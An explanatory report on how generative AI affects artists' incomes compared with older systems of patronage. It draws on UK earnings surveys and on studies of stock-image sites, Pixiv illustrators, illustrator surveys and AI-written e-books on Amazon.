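# Artists' incomes under generative AI, compared with the patronage that supported artists before the art market

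## How artists are paid and what generative models change

Painters, illustrators, writers and musicians have lived on wages from courts and churches, orders from private buyers, sales to strangers and payments for each copy of a work. Many have also relied on a second job or a spouse's income. Since 2022 they have faced competition from generative models, which are AI systems trained on very large numbers of existing works to produce text, images or music on request. A magazine editor who used to hire an illustrator can now type a description and get a picture within a minute.

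Some commentators expect generative AI to push artists back towards patronage, in which a person or institution pays for an artist's time, loyalty or specified works, not for copies sold to the public. Patronage supported many European artists before large numbers of people paid for pictures, books and concert tickets. Whether the comparison is useful depends on how each way of paying artists works, and on how artists were faring before generative models arrived.

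### Four ways of paying an artist

A patron who pays a wage or retainer buys the artist's time. A court musician receives the same sum in an unproductive year as in a productive one, so the patron bears the risk that the work comes slowly or turns out badly. The patron also decides what the artist makes, though a trusting patron may leave much of that choice to the artist. The artist's risk is dependence on a single payer, who may die, run out of money or lose interest.

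A commission is a work that the buyer orders and prices before the artist makes it. Churches commissioned altarpieces, and publishers and advertisers commission cover art, articles and jingles. The buyer sets the subject and usually the deadline. The buyer and the artist share the risk. The buyer may dislike the result. The artist loses money if the job takes twice as long as planned, and earns nothing between jobs.

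On the open market, artists make works at their own risk and sell them to buyers they may not know, as many Dutch painters did in the seventeenth century. A painter buys the canvas and works for weeks before a sale, and may never recover the money or the time. In exchange, the painter chooses the subject, though a painter with rent to pay will tend to paint whatever has sold recently.

A royalty is a payment to a creator for each sale, stream or licence of a work. It depends on copyright, the legal right to control copying, which Britain first enacted in 1710. Without that right, anyone with a press could print a book and owe the author nothing. The writer chooses what to write, a publisher usually decides whether it reaches the shops, and its earnings depend on how many people buy it. *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2018* (Kretschmer, Azqueta Gavaldon and colleagues, 2019) reports a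 median royalty rate of 10% for hardbacks and 8% for paperbacks. At 8% of the cover price, a £10 paperback that sells 3,000 copies earns its author £2,400.

Publishers can take on part of an author's risk by paying an advance. Wood (2026), a literary agent, describes the advance in *When can writers quit their day job?* as a loan repaid from royalties, though the author normally keeps the money even if royalties never cover it. Advances have become less common. Among UK authors who spend at least half their working time writing, 82% said in 2006 that they had received one, compared with 69% in 2018. By 2022, nearly half of all authors who responded to a survey, a wider group, had never received one, according to *Authors' Earnings in the UK* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2023). Buy-outs, in which the author takes a single payment and gives up later royalties, became more common. Among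 authors who spend at least half their working time writing, 31% signed one in 2018 and 38% in 2022. A buy-out spares the author the risk of poor sales but pays nothing extra if the book succeeds.

### Incomes before generative models

The best long record of artists' pay covers British writers. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects copying fees for its members, has funded surveys of their earnings since 2006. The surveys track "primary occupation authors", who spend at least half their working time writing. The figures below come from *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022) and show this group's self-employed income from writing. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone earns the same, to 1, where one person earns everything.

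| Survey | Tax year | Median | Median in 2021 pounds | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2004/05 | £12,330 | £17,608 | 0.63 |
| 2014 | 2012/13 | £11,000 | £12,455 | 0.69 |
| 2018 | 2016/17 | £10,497 | £11,329 | 0.71 |
| 2022 | 2019/20 | £8,000 | £8,207 | 0.72 |
| 2022 | 2020/21 | £7,000 | £7,000 | 0.70 |

Writers' median pay fell by 60% in real terms between 2006 and the last survey, or by 53% if the series stops before the pandemic. That survey closed in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so generative models can have contributed almost nothing to the decline. Most of the difference between writers' incomes in 2006 and today therefore has other causes.

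It is more certain that incomes fell than by how much. Each wave of the survey relied on whoever chose to answer and did not follow the same people over time, so Thomas and colleagues caution against comparing waves closely. Their £7,000 figure is based on 588 answers. In 2018, respondents reported higher average payments from ALCS than the society's own accounts showed for its members, so the survey probably under-represented low earners and overstated typical earnings.

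Few writers could live on their earnings from writing. In 2020/21, primary occupation authors had a median personal income of £21,479 from all sources and a median household income of £45,000, about 16% of which came from writing. The share of these authors whose entire personal income came from writing fell from 40% in 2006 to 28% in 2018 and 19% in 2022. The median income of these full-time writers was only £16,000.

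Kretschmer and colleagues found in 2018 that the top tenth of writers took about 70% of all earnings from writing. Across all their respondents, including occasional writers, the mean was £16,096 and the median £3,000. For the 2014 wave, Queen Mary University of London's *Bottom 50 per cent of UK authors made less than £10,500 in 2013* reports that the top 5% of authors earned 42% of the income and the bottom half 7%. The 2022 survey's lower figure for the top tenth, 47%, probably doesn't show a move towards equality, because it covers authors' total personal income, including salaries from other jobs, and the Gini coefficient for writing income alone hardly changed.

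The £7,000 median is still the standard figure for authors. Wood cited it in November 2026, warning that it predates AI-made books in online shops. CREATe, the Glasgow research centre behind the 2018 and 2022 surveys, has since studied other professions. It published a survey of freelance journalists (CREATe, 2024), and its *UK Audiovisual Performers* (2024) describes the same mixture of very unequal earnings, other work and help from the household. Visual artists do little better. CREATe's *New Report* (2024), based on a survey of 1,451 of them, gives a median self-employed income of £12,500 for those whose main occupation is making art, 47.5% less in real terms than in 2010.

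Artists earn even less from selling finished work. *Understanding UK Artists' Livelihoods* (Jarvis, Barker and Henry, 2025) surveyed 271 visual artists who answered an open call, a small and self-selected group. In 2024, 56% made under £5,000 from selling art, and only 13% made more than £15,000. Income from art is also low in Australia. *Australian artists earn only $23,200 a year from their art* (InDaily Queensland, 2024) reports that artists' creative income averaged A$23,200 in 2021–22, and their total income averaged A$54,500 once teaching and other jobs were included.

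### Why a few earn most of the money

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave the usual explanation of why first-rank performers earn so much more than second-rank ones when most of the audience can barely tell them apart. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* summarises it as two conditions that must hold together. Lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent, so that several mediocre concerts do not add up to one superb one, and one performance must be able to serve a very large audience at little extra cost. Living Economics, a teaching site, illustrates the second condition with an author who tells a tale once to a publisher, who can then copy it as many times as readers want.

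Suppose 10,000 people each want to hear one singer this year, and all of them slightly prefer singer A to singer B. If both singers can only perform live, and each can seat 5,000 people a year, A sells out and the other 5,000 listeners go to B. A earns more than B only by charging more per ticket. If both instead sell recordings at the same price, all 10,000 people buy A's and B earns nothing. The gap in talent is the same, but recordings remove the limit on how many people A can serve.

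Moshe Adler, another economist, disputes the role of talent, arguing in a 1985 paper and again in *Stardom and Talent* (2005) that stars can emerge among artists of equal ability. People enjoy art more when they know something about it and can discuss it with others, so they choose artists their friends already know, and an early lead gained by luck grows. Kretschmer and colleagues similarly argue that once a book has enough readers, others read it because those readers did. If Rosen is right, an AI model that makes work as good as a star's threatens the star. On Adler's account the star is safer, because audiences are partly paying for something they can share with others, which an endless supply of competent new songs does not provide.

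Neither account explains why so many people stay in a trade with such odds. Economists of the arts answer that artists get part of their reward from the work itself, which they call psychic income. In their models an artist takes other jobs to cover living costs and spends the remaining time on art, so a better-paid day job may even mean fewer hours at it. Low pay therefore does not drive artists out as it would drive out, say, bookkeepers. The British surveys fit this: in every wave between 46% and 51% of respondents gave at least half their working time to writing, while median pay fell by more than half. (Writers who had given up altogether would not have answered, so the test is a weak one.)

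### How a generative model can lower or raise income

An artist's income from art is the number of works sold times the average payment for each, minus costs. Generative models can change all three.

The most obvious loss to artists is commissions that clients no longer offer. A client who needs a picture of a lighthouse for a newsletter may use a generated one as a substitute, which in economics means a good that buyers choose in place of another. Commissions are especially easy to replace because the buyer often wants an image for a particular purpose and does not much care who made it.

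Royalties and open-market sales can fall even if no buyer deliberately chooses machine-made work. If the number of books or songs on sale grows faster than customers' spending, the average work earns less, an effect known as market dilution. Fees can also fall, even for artists who keep all their clients, because both sides know when they negotiate that the client now has a cheap alternative.

Generative models also save artists time. About a third of UK novelists use AI in their work, mainly for tasks such as looking up information, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely*. Who benefits from the saved time depends on how the artist is paid. A novelist on royalties who finishes a book two months early keeps those two months. An illustrator who charges by the job benefits only until clients learn how little time the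 job now takes. Lower prices may also attract new buyers. A café owner who would never have paid £300 for a poster might pay £100.

Artists' incomes could rise or fall, depending on the size of each effect. A hypothetical illustrator who does 40 jobs a year at £250 takes in £10,000. If the fee drops to £200 and the lower price attracts enough new clients for 55 jobs, the total rises to £11,000. If instead clients make their simpler pictures themselves and 25 jobs remain at £200, it falls to £5,000. Economic theory allows both outcomes, so only evidence about how buyers behave can show which one occurs. The answer may differ between portrait painters and stock illustrators, or between the top tenth of a profession and everyone else.

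Surveys of artists do not settle whether generative AI has lowered their incomes. IFOW, the Institute for the Future of Work, which published the novelists' survey with Cambridge, reports that 39% of novelists said generative AI had already hurt their income. In a report that the Society of Authors and other creators' organisations released in January 2026, 86% of authors said so, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*. Novelists are only some of all authors, and people harmed by AI may have been more likely to answer a survey from groups campaigning for regulation. The New Publishing Standard, a trade site, called the second report "better at describing distress than diagnosing its causes". That seems fair, because writers can see that their income has dropped but not what it would have been without AI.

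Artists' losses also have causes other than generative AI. CREATe's researchers cite the pandemic and Brexit to explain the losses of British visual artists. In the United States, freelance journalism fees began to stagnate two decades before ChatGPT, according to National Writers Union data used in Novak and byers (2026), *Freelance journalism rates have barely changed since 2000*.

Difference-in-differences studies provide better evidence. They compare how earnings changed over the same months for a group that generative models affect, such as illustrators on a freelance website, and a similar group that they do not. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as inflation. However, a suitable comparison group is hard to find because few kinds of creative work are now entirely unaffected by the models. Displaced artists may also move into the comparison group's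 trade and lower pay there.

### Five questions for any way of paying artists

The same five questions can be put to a court painter's contract and to a streaming service.

- Who pays? It may be one prince, a few hundred collectors or millions of subscribers, and an artist with one payer can lose everything at once.
- For what do they pay? A buyer who wants a finished image can get it elsewhere more easily than one who wants a particular person's time or company.
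- Who bears the risk? Someone loses when a work fails to sell or takes too long, and advances, wages and fixed fees each put that loss on a different person.
- Who chooses the work? The answer is seldom one person, since even an artist with no patron has to guess what buyers will like.
- How many artists can live on it? This is the hardest to answer for the past, because archives preserve the contracts of successful artists far better than the names of those who gave up. For British writers on the eve of generative AI there is at least a rough number: about one in five of those who gave most of their working time to writing had no other income of their own.

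## Illustrators: stock images, fan art and commissions

Illustrators earn money by licensing ready-made pictures through websites, selling subscriptions and drawings to fans, and taking orders from clients. AI-generated images compete with all three kinds of work. Economists know most about stock images and fan art, because websites keep dated records of every upload. Nobody keeps such records for most commissions, so the evidence about them comes mainly from surveys.

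### Stock images

A stock-image site sells licences to existing photographs and illustrations. A journalist writing about petrol prices might search it for a picture of a woman filling up her car. Artists sell on the open market, so they choose their own subjects and bear the whole risk that an image won't sell.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock image sites, which offers almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures. Every picture costs the same, and the artist receives 33% of the net price. If a plan costs $30 a month and allows ten pictures, the artist earns about $1 each time a subscriber uses one. At that rate, an artist needs 1,000 licences a month to earn $12,000 a year. In the study, 73% of the images had never sold.

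In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-generated images, and the policy took effect six months later. Artists had to label every image they made wholly or partly with a generative model, and anyone who lied risked losing their account and all their pictures. The "editorial" category, which covers pictures of real brands and pictures for news stories, remained closed to AI images, mainly because of copyright concerns.

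That refusal created a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam sorted about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists into 1,841 small markets, each built around a search term. They used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare changes in markets that AI images could enter, such as "tennis ball", with changes in markets closed to AI images, such as "Starbucks".

*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates from the same project. Each figure below is the change in markets that allow AI images, relative to markets that do not.

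| Per month | 2025 draft | 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all kinds | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists, all kinds | +89% | +47% |
| Active non-AI artists | −22% | −29% |
| Sales, all kinds | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

The draft states its effects as logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. For example, a coefficient of 0.786 for new images means a rise of 119%. The draft's introduction quotes some of the logarithms as if they were already percentages, which is why Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, an article for Stanford's business school, puts the rise at 78%.

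In both versions, sales of non-AI images fell by roughly 30%, which is the result that matters most to human artists. The versions differ on sales per artist when AI users are included. In the draft, total sales grew more slowly than the number of artists, so sales per artist fell by 22%. In the 2026 estimates, total sales grew faster than the number of artists, and sales per artist rose by 24%. Both versions show market dilution, with sales per image falling by 33% in the draft and 23% in the 2026 estimates.

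Suppose 100 artists who do not use AI sell 1,000 images between them, or ten each. On the 2026 estimates, 71 of them remain and sell 720 images, or 10.1 each. If the 29 who left had also been selling ten each, the remaining artists as a group lost no sales. But non-AI production fell by only 15%, so the remaining artists made about 20% more pictures each, on average, for about the same sales.

But the artists who left were probably selling less than the others. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on older sales records to predict whether a picture would sell, and used the prediction as a measure of quality. After the policy change, the quality of new non-AI images rose slightly, by 2% in the newer estimates, which suggests that weaker artists gave up. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar. If the 29 leavers had been selling only five images each, the 71 who stayed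 would have gone from 855 sales to 720, a fall of 16%. The leavers would still have lost more per person, because they lost all their sales.

Some of the 29 may not have left. The count covers artists who upload non-AI images in a given month, so an illustrator who switches to AI images drops out of it. Others seem to have left before they faced much competition. The number of active non-AI artists fell by 16% in the six months between the announcement and the start of the policy.

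The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They would understate the damage if clients cancelled their subscriptions and generated their own pictures, because those clients would buy fewer images of both tennis balls and Starbucks, and the method subtracts that shared loss. Goldberg and Lam think few buyers do this, because they come to the site for pictures with clear legal ownership. The estimates would overstate the damage if artists whom AI pushed out of the tennis-ball market started photographing coffee shops, because the comparison markets would then have grown. Goldberg and Lam tried to reduce this second problem with another comparison group, weighted by how much its pictures differed from those in the affected markets, and got largely similar results. The sales measure also records only whether an image has ever sold, so it misses income from repeat sales.

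Non-AI artists had more protection in markets for pictures of people, because these pictures need a signed release from the model, which is awkward to obtain for a computer-generated face. Markets consisting mainly of such pictures lost about 20% of their non-AI artists, against 24% elsewhere. In the smallest markets, almost all production shifted to AI. That is worrying for illustrators who hope to survive by specialising. Newer estimates suggest they are doing so, with AI images clustering in similar subjects and styles and non-AI artists moving into niches.

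Other sites have taken in AI images on a similar scale. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports a count by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke, who found about 313 million AI images and 342 million photographs on Adobe Stock. The AI images were added within three years, compared with about twenty for the rest. Copyright lawyers follow such figures because American courts consider harm to the market for original works when deciding whether AI companies may train on those works without permission.

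### Fan art on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. Viewing is free, and artists make money by selling monthly subscriptions to extra work or by drawing fans' requests for a fee. Pixiv keeps 10% of payments made through its own services. Few members do much business, and only about 2% of the site's illustrators linked to a shop or subscription page in most of their posts.

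On 3 October 2022 an American company, Anlatan, added an image generator to its writing service NovelAI, with subscriptions from $10 a month. The generator was unusually good at the Japanese style. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics. A comic needs the same character, with the same hair and clothes, in panel after panel, and the generator drew the character slightly differently each time.

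Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this gap as their experiment in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch, and compared their uploads up to March 2023. Fewer than 0.5% of these artists switched to posting mainly AI work, so the results describe people who kept drawing while others generated images.

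Illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. The minority with commercial links in most of their posts cut theirs by 14.3%, and the others by 9.4%. The most prolific 1% of illustrators posted about 15% less, while the least prolific half posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that beginners may have used AI for sketches and details. They argue that earlier studies found larger declines on other sites, of 21% to 38%, because the researchers had looked at the busiest and best-known artists.

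Viewers' attention fell further than uploads did. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% relative to comics. This was partly because newcomers who used AI posted about 15 illustrations a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

Artists might also have posted less out of anger, or for fear that someone would train a model on their pictures. To separate these motives from competition, Kim and colleagues compared the franchises that most fan art is based on, such as Pokémon and Naruto, because some received far more AI pictures than others. Bookmarks fell more in the franchises with the most AI pictures, and this relationship was strong. Uploads also fell more there, but that link was weaker and not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.075). Competition for viewers therefore explains the drop in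 bookmarks well, but only some of the drop in uploads.

The 15% of illustrators whose subjects attracted the most AI pictures made small changes to what they drew. They used fewer of the descriptive tags that AI users favoured, which fell from about 20% of their tags to 18%. They also spread their work over more franchises, which could put off fans who follow an artist for one set of characters.

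None of this measures income. If a steady share of the people who bookmark a picture later become subscribers, a 30% fall in bookmarks means 30% fewer new subscribers, although existing ones may stay for years. The study also covers only the first six months after the launch, when comics were hard to generate, and that protection seems to have weakened since. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), an article for a Brazilian comics site, reports that British comic artists have now lost jobs to AI as well, and that clients have hired some of them to redraw AI pictures.

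### Lost commissions

In an early study of commissions, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), Zhang, Yuan and Xiong looked at a large Chinese site where clients order art. After a powerful image model leaked onto the internet, average prices fell by more than half, orders more than doubled as cheaper pictures brought in new customers, and total revenue rose. But an artist who still drew by hand at the new prices needed more than twice as many jobs to earn the same, so only people who worked much faster could gain. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because many clients have since learned to generate pictures themselves.

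In 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed 549 illustrators. Of these, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous 12 months, and 22% of those said it had fallen by more than half. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* reported the results. The Beijing newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) summarised that report and gives most of the detailed figures.

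Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over the year, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. These are large sums compared with the median self-employed income of visual artists, which CREATe found to be £12,500. They are guesses, since a client who generates a picture rarely tells the illustrator what the job would have paid. The association warned against blaming AI for everything, and pointed to a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets.

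Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The reason is unclear from the survey. Marginalised illustrators may have depended more on the small, low-paid jobs that clients find easiest to replace, or they may have been more inclined to answer if they had lost work.

Surveys of other groups give very different numbers. *The Silent Collapse*, by the picture-agency association CEPIC, cites a Society of Authors figure for illustrators in early 2024. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey by the Association of Photographers, a mostly British body. *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026) summarises a survey by Japan's Freelance League of many kinds of creative workers, including illustrators and manga artists. A second Japanese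 survey was far smaller.

| Who answered | Number | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK illustrators, 2024 | not given | lost work to AI | 26% |
| UK illustrators, 2026 | 549 | lost work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| Photographers, 2026 | about 600 | lost commissioned work to AI | 58% |
| Japanese creative workers | about 25,000 | lost income to AI | 12% |
| Japanese creative workers, second survey | about 300 | lost income to AI | 22% |

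Chance explains little of the spread. With 300 answers drawn at random, a result of 22% would have a margin of error of about five points either way, too small to reach 12%. The wording of the questions explains more. An illustrator who lost one £80 job to AI and then had a record year has lost work but not income. Also, among the same people, the share who have ever lost work can only rise over time, even if AI takes no more jobs this year than last.

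Who chose to answer probably matters most. The Association of Illustrators invited everyone to answer the British survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, including people whom AI had not affected. But it opened the invitation with a list of harms, such as reduced fees and imitation of artists' styles, and said it would use the answers for campaigning and talks with government. An illustrator who has lost clients has more reason to spend ten minutes on that form than one who has plenty of work.

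A small difference in willingness to reply can change a survey's result a lot. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 illustrators, 2,000 have lost work to AI. If one in ten of those 2,000 replies, and one in thirty of the other 8,000, the survey receives 200 replies from people who lost work and 267 from people who did not. Even if everyone answers truthfully, 43% of the replies are from people who lost work, compared with 20% of the whole group. A survey with 25,000 replies can have the same problem, but it is harder to fill one that size with people who feel strongly.

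The rise from 32% to 46% is more informative than either number if similar people answered in both years, which isn't certain. The 2026 report also draws on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people. If the 32% comes from that much larger group, part of the increase may reflect a change in who replied.

The headline figure from the photographers' survey can mislead about income. About 600 of the association's 3,000 members answered, and 58% of them had lost commissioned work to AI, the same share as a year earlier. According to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*, the average loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900. But PetaPixel reports that respondents' income rose by 10% over the year, even though commissions fell. Photographers may have replaced lost jobs with better-paid ones, or those who did worst may have left the profession, and with it the association,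 before the second survey.

Illustrators' earnings are similarly split. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a survey of 1,500 illustrators in which median earnings were rising for full-timers in Britain and the United States and falling for part-timers. More of them were also taking jobs outside illustration. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, one contributor calls business "the busiest we've ever been", while Sasha Lsrblst, an illustrator for 16 years with clients such as Adobe, is thinking of doing something else. Kyle Webster, who used to work for Adobe, said that most of the freelancers without agents he met at conferences were struggling. Agents bring in clients who want a particular artist, and those clients are the least likely to accept a generated substitute.

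### Briefs, repairs and deadlines

Many illustrators who keep their clients find that the job has changed. In a traditional commission, the client describes what the picture is for, the illustrator sends rough sketches, the client picks one, and the illustrator draws the final version. Illustrators had the most influence over the picture at the sketch stage. Now 62% of the British respondents have received AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board, a collection of pictures that shows the look the client wants. In those commissions, the client has already settled much of the composition, lighting and style before the illustrator starts.

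Clients had also asked 36% of the respondents to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. A generated picture may have errors that a person must fix, such as the wrong number of fingers or a character whose jacket changes between pages. This repair work is paid, and it shows that clients cannot yet do without illustrators entirely, but demand for it will shrink as the models make fewer mistakes.

Illustrators also face lower fees and shorter deadlines. 新京报 reports that 31% were pressed to accept lower fees and 27% had to deliver faster. The Japanese freelancers described the same demands, and some of their clients also insisted that they use AI tools. Clients reason that half the work is already done, or that a machine could do it in a minute.

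A lower fee for a shorter job can make an illustrator poorer even if the daily rate rises. Suppose an illustrator used to receive £400 for a picture that took four days, two for the sketches and two for the final drawing. The client now supplies an AI sketch and pays £220 for the last two days, which raises the daily rate from £100 to £110. But the illustrator now needs 100 commissions instead of 50 to fill 200 working days a year, and must find the extra 50 in unpaid time. If the illustrator gets only 60 commissions in a year, income falls from £20,000 to £13,200.

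Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* found that 84.8% of American creative professionals felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming. Adobe sells AI tools, so its survey has the opposite bias to a trade association's. Its respondents may also hold different positions in the trade. A salaried designer who generates ideas with AI receives the same salary and has more time to choose among them, but a freelance illustrator who used to sell those sketches loses the fee.

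## Writers: self-published books and freelance work

Like illustrators, most writers both sell work at their own risk, such as books, and write articles, product descriptions and translations for clients. Generative models compete with both kinds of work. Economists can follow the book trade closely because Amazon ranks e-books by sales and shows how many readers have rated each one. For client work, they mostly have to count advertisements on freelance websites.

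### Self-published novels on Amazon

A novelist who publishes through Amazon sets the price and collects a royalty on each copy. No publisher selects the book or pays an advance, so the author bears the whole risk. Listing a book costs almost nothing, but until recently writing one took months. *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article by Krass for an MIT research centre, reports that Bill Johns has put 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to add ten a week, the most that Amazon allows. Some have never sold a copy. A romance author who goes by Coral Hart published 200 AI-written novels under 21 pen names in one year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per book.

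*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how such books affect other authors' sales. The researchers took a random sample of self-published e-books in popular genres such as romance, crime and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026, and left out titles that had hardly sold. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures, and the researchers borrowed, bought or requested the full text of 14,419 books. They ran every chapter through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or a generative model wrote a passage. The table shows sales up to 90 days after release, including advance orders.

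| Share of the text detected as AI | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A title in the bottom row earned about half as much, on average, as one with no AI text. But these figures cover three years in which the models improved quickly, and the AI-heavy books went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of the sample's sales by the spring of 2026. A few did extremely well, and the most successful took in $643,000 in a year from 80,431 copies, before Amazon's commission.

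Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled titles that sold at least one copy in a quarter rose 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue rose 8.9-fold. Average revenue per selling title therefore fell to about 46% of its starting level.

That figure overstates the damage because the sample contains nothing released before 2023. In the first quarter every book in it was new, but three years later it also held twelve quarters' worth of older books, and most novels sell best when they come out. If 100 titles appeared every quarter, and each earned $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in each later one, the average title would earn $1,000 at the start. In the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 titles would earn $340,000 between them, or $262 each. The average would have fallen by 74%, even though each new title earned as much as earlier ones had at the same age.

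If authors had released books at a steady rate, the sample's catalogue would also have grown 13-fold over those thirteen quarters. It grew 38.3-fold, so authors released about three times as many books in an average quarter as in the first one. The increase in new titles is real, but the 46% figure cannot measure how much income anyone lost because of it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books of the same age. For each release year, they averaged the revenue titles earned in their first 90 days, counting only titles that sold at least one copy. The average rose for books released in 2024, then fell below its 2023 level for books released in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell in six of eight genre groups, and in seven of eight when only books with no AI text were counted. Low-earning AI titles cannot explain the declines among books with no AI text, because those averages exclude them.

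Revenue from books without AI text rose in only one group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it grew by 35%. AI-heavy books reached that group last and in the smallest numbers, which is consistent with AI books causing the losses elsewhere. It is also consistent with readers turning to fantasy in those years and buying fewer thrillers, and with only eight groups, it is hard to tell these explanations apart. The researchers describe their comparisons as associational, although American courts have been asking for evidence of market dilution in copyright cases.

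### A shared pool of subscription money

Many self-published novelists also earn money from Kindle Unlimited (now called Kindle+ on Amazon's help pages), a monthly subscription that lets readers borrow as many books as they like. Authors who enrol an e-book may not sell it anywhere else. Amazon put authors' total earnings from the programme at $67.0 million in June 2026.

According to Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, the company decides each month how much money to put into a fund, then divides it among authors according to how many pages of their books subscribers read for the first time. Authorlink reproduces an example from Amazon's site. If the fund is $10 million and subscribers read 100 million pages, an author whose 100-page book 100 people finish gets $1,000. Real payments are far smaller. *Amazon KDP Select Program Global Fund (USA)* shows that authors received between 0.40 and 0.50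 cents for each page read by American readers from 2015 to 2024. At 0.45 cents a page, an author earns $1.35 when a subscriber finishes a 300-page novel.

New books in a pool like this can lower the income of authors who have lost no readers. If a fund pays $1 million for 200 million pages read, the rate is half a cent a page, and a crime novelist whose books account for a million of those pages receives $5,000. If AI-written romances then add 50 million pages of reading and the fund stays the same, the rate drops to 0.4 cents and she receives $4,000 for the same million pages. If readers bought books one at a time, the romances would not have reduced her income. Music streaming services share out money in a similar way.

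Amazon can prevent this by enlarging the fund. In the example, another $250,000 would restore the old rate. The payment per page was stable up to 2024, which suggests that Amazon increased the fund roughly in line with reading during that time. If the fund grows in line with reading, an author loses money mainly when her own readers read AI-written books instead of hers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found some evidence that subscriptions help AI-heavy books. Books with no AI text outsold them everywhere, but in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, the lead in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller. The payment pool might not be the reason, because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so a new pen name with 20 quickly written novels has a better chance there than in a shop where each book costs $5. The sales data also do not separate borrowed books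 from bought ones. The study's revenue figure is copies multiplied by price, which may be very different from what the author received for a borrowed book.

### Authors who keep writing

A larger study of Amazon, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), gives a less alarming picture. It covers English-language e-books in all 30 of Amazon's categories. Authors and publishers released about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. Travel grew most, with about nine times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022.

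Reimers and Waldfogel ran the free previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and estimated that 23% of books released in 2023 contained AI text, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues found AI text in only 37% of their books, partly because they had excluded titles with no sales. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures, so they used the number of reader ratings as a stand-in. Books containing AI text received 61% fewer ratings on average than other books from the same category and month.

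Much of that gap arises because newer authors use AI more. In eight smaller categories, authors whose first book appeared after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for authors who had published before. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the ones with AI text still did 29% worse in 2025. The new books also seem to compete mainly in the middle of the market. In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most popular new books of the month had no more ratings than before, while books further down the list had more.

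Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released in the same eight categories since 2008 and followed established authors, those who had started between 2010 and 2022. These authors' output stayed level until the middle of 2023 and rose from 2024. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), the latest version of the paper, reports that their output of books without AI text has been stable, so the increase consists of books that contain some. Stock photographers and Pixiv illustrators, by contrast, made fewer pictures after AI images arrived.

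Writers' incomes can fall even when their output stays the same. A novelist who publishes two books a year and makes $4,000 from each earns $8,000. If each book now makes $2,800, she earns $5,600 but still appears in the data as an author of two books. She may carry on for years because she enjoys writing and has a day job that pays the rent. Books also take a long time to write, so many of those released in 2025 reflect decisions made in 2023 or 2024. An author might even publish more to make up for lower earnings on each title.

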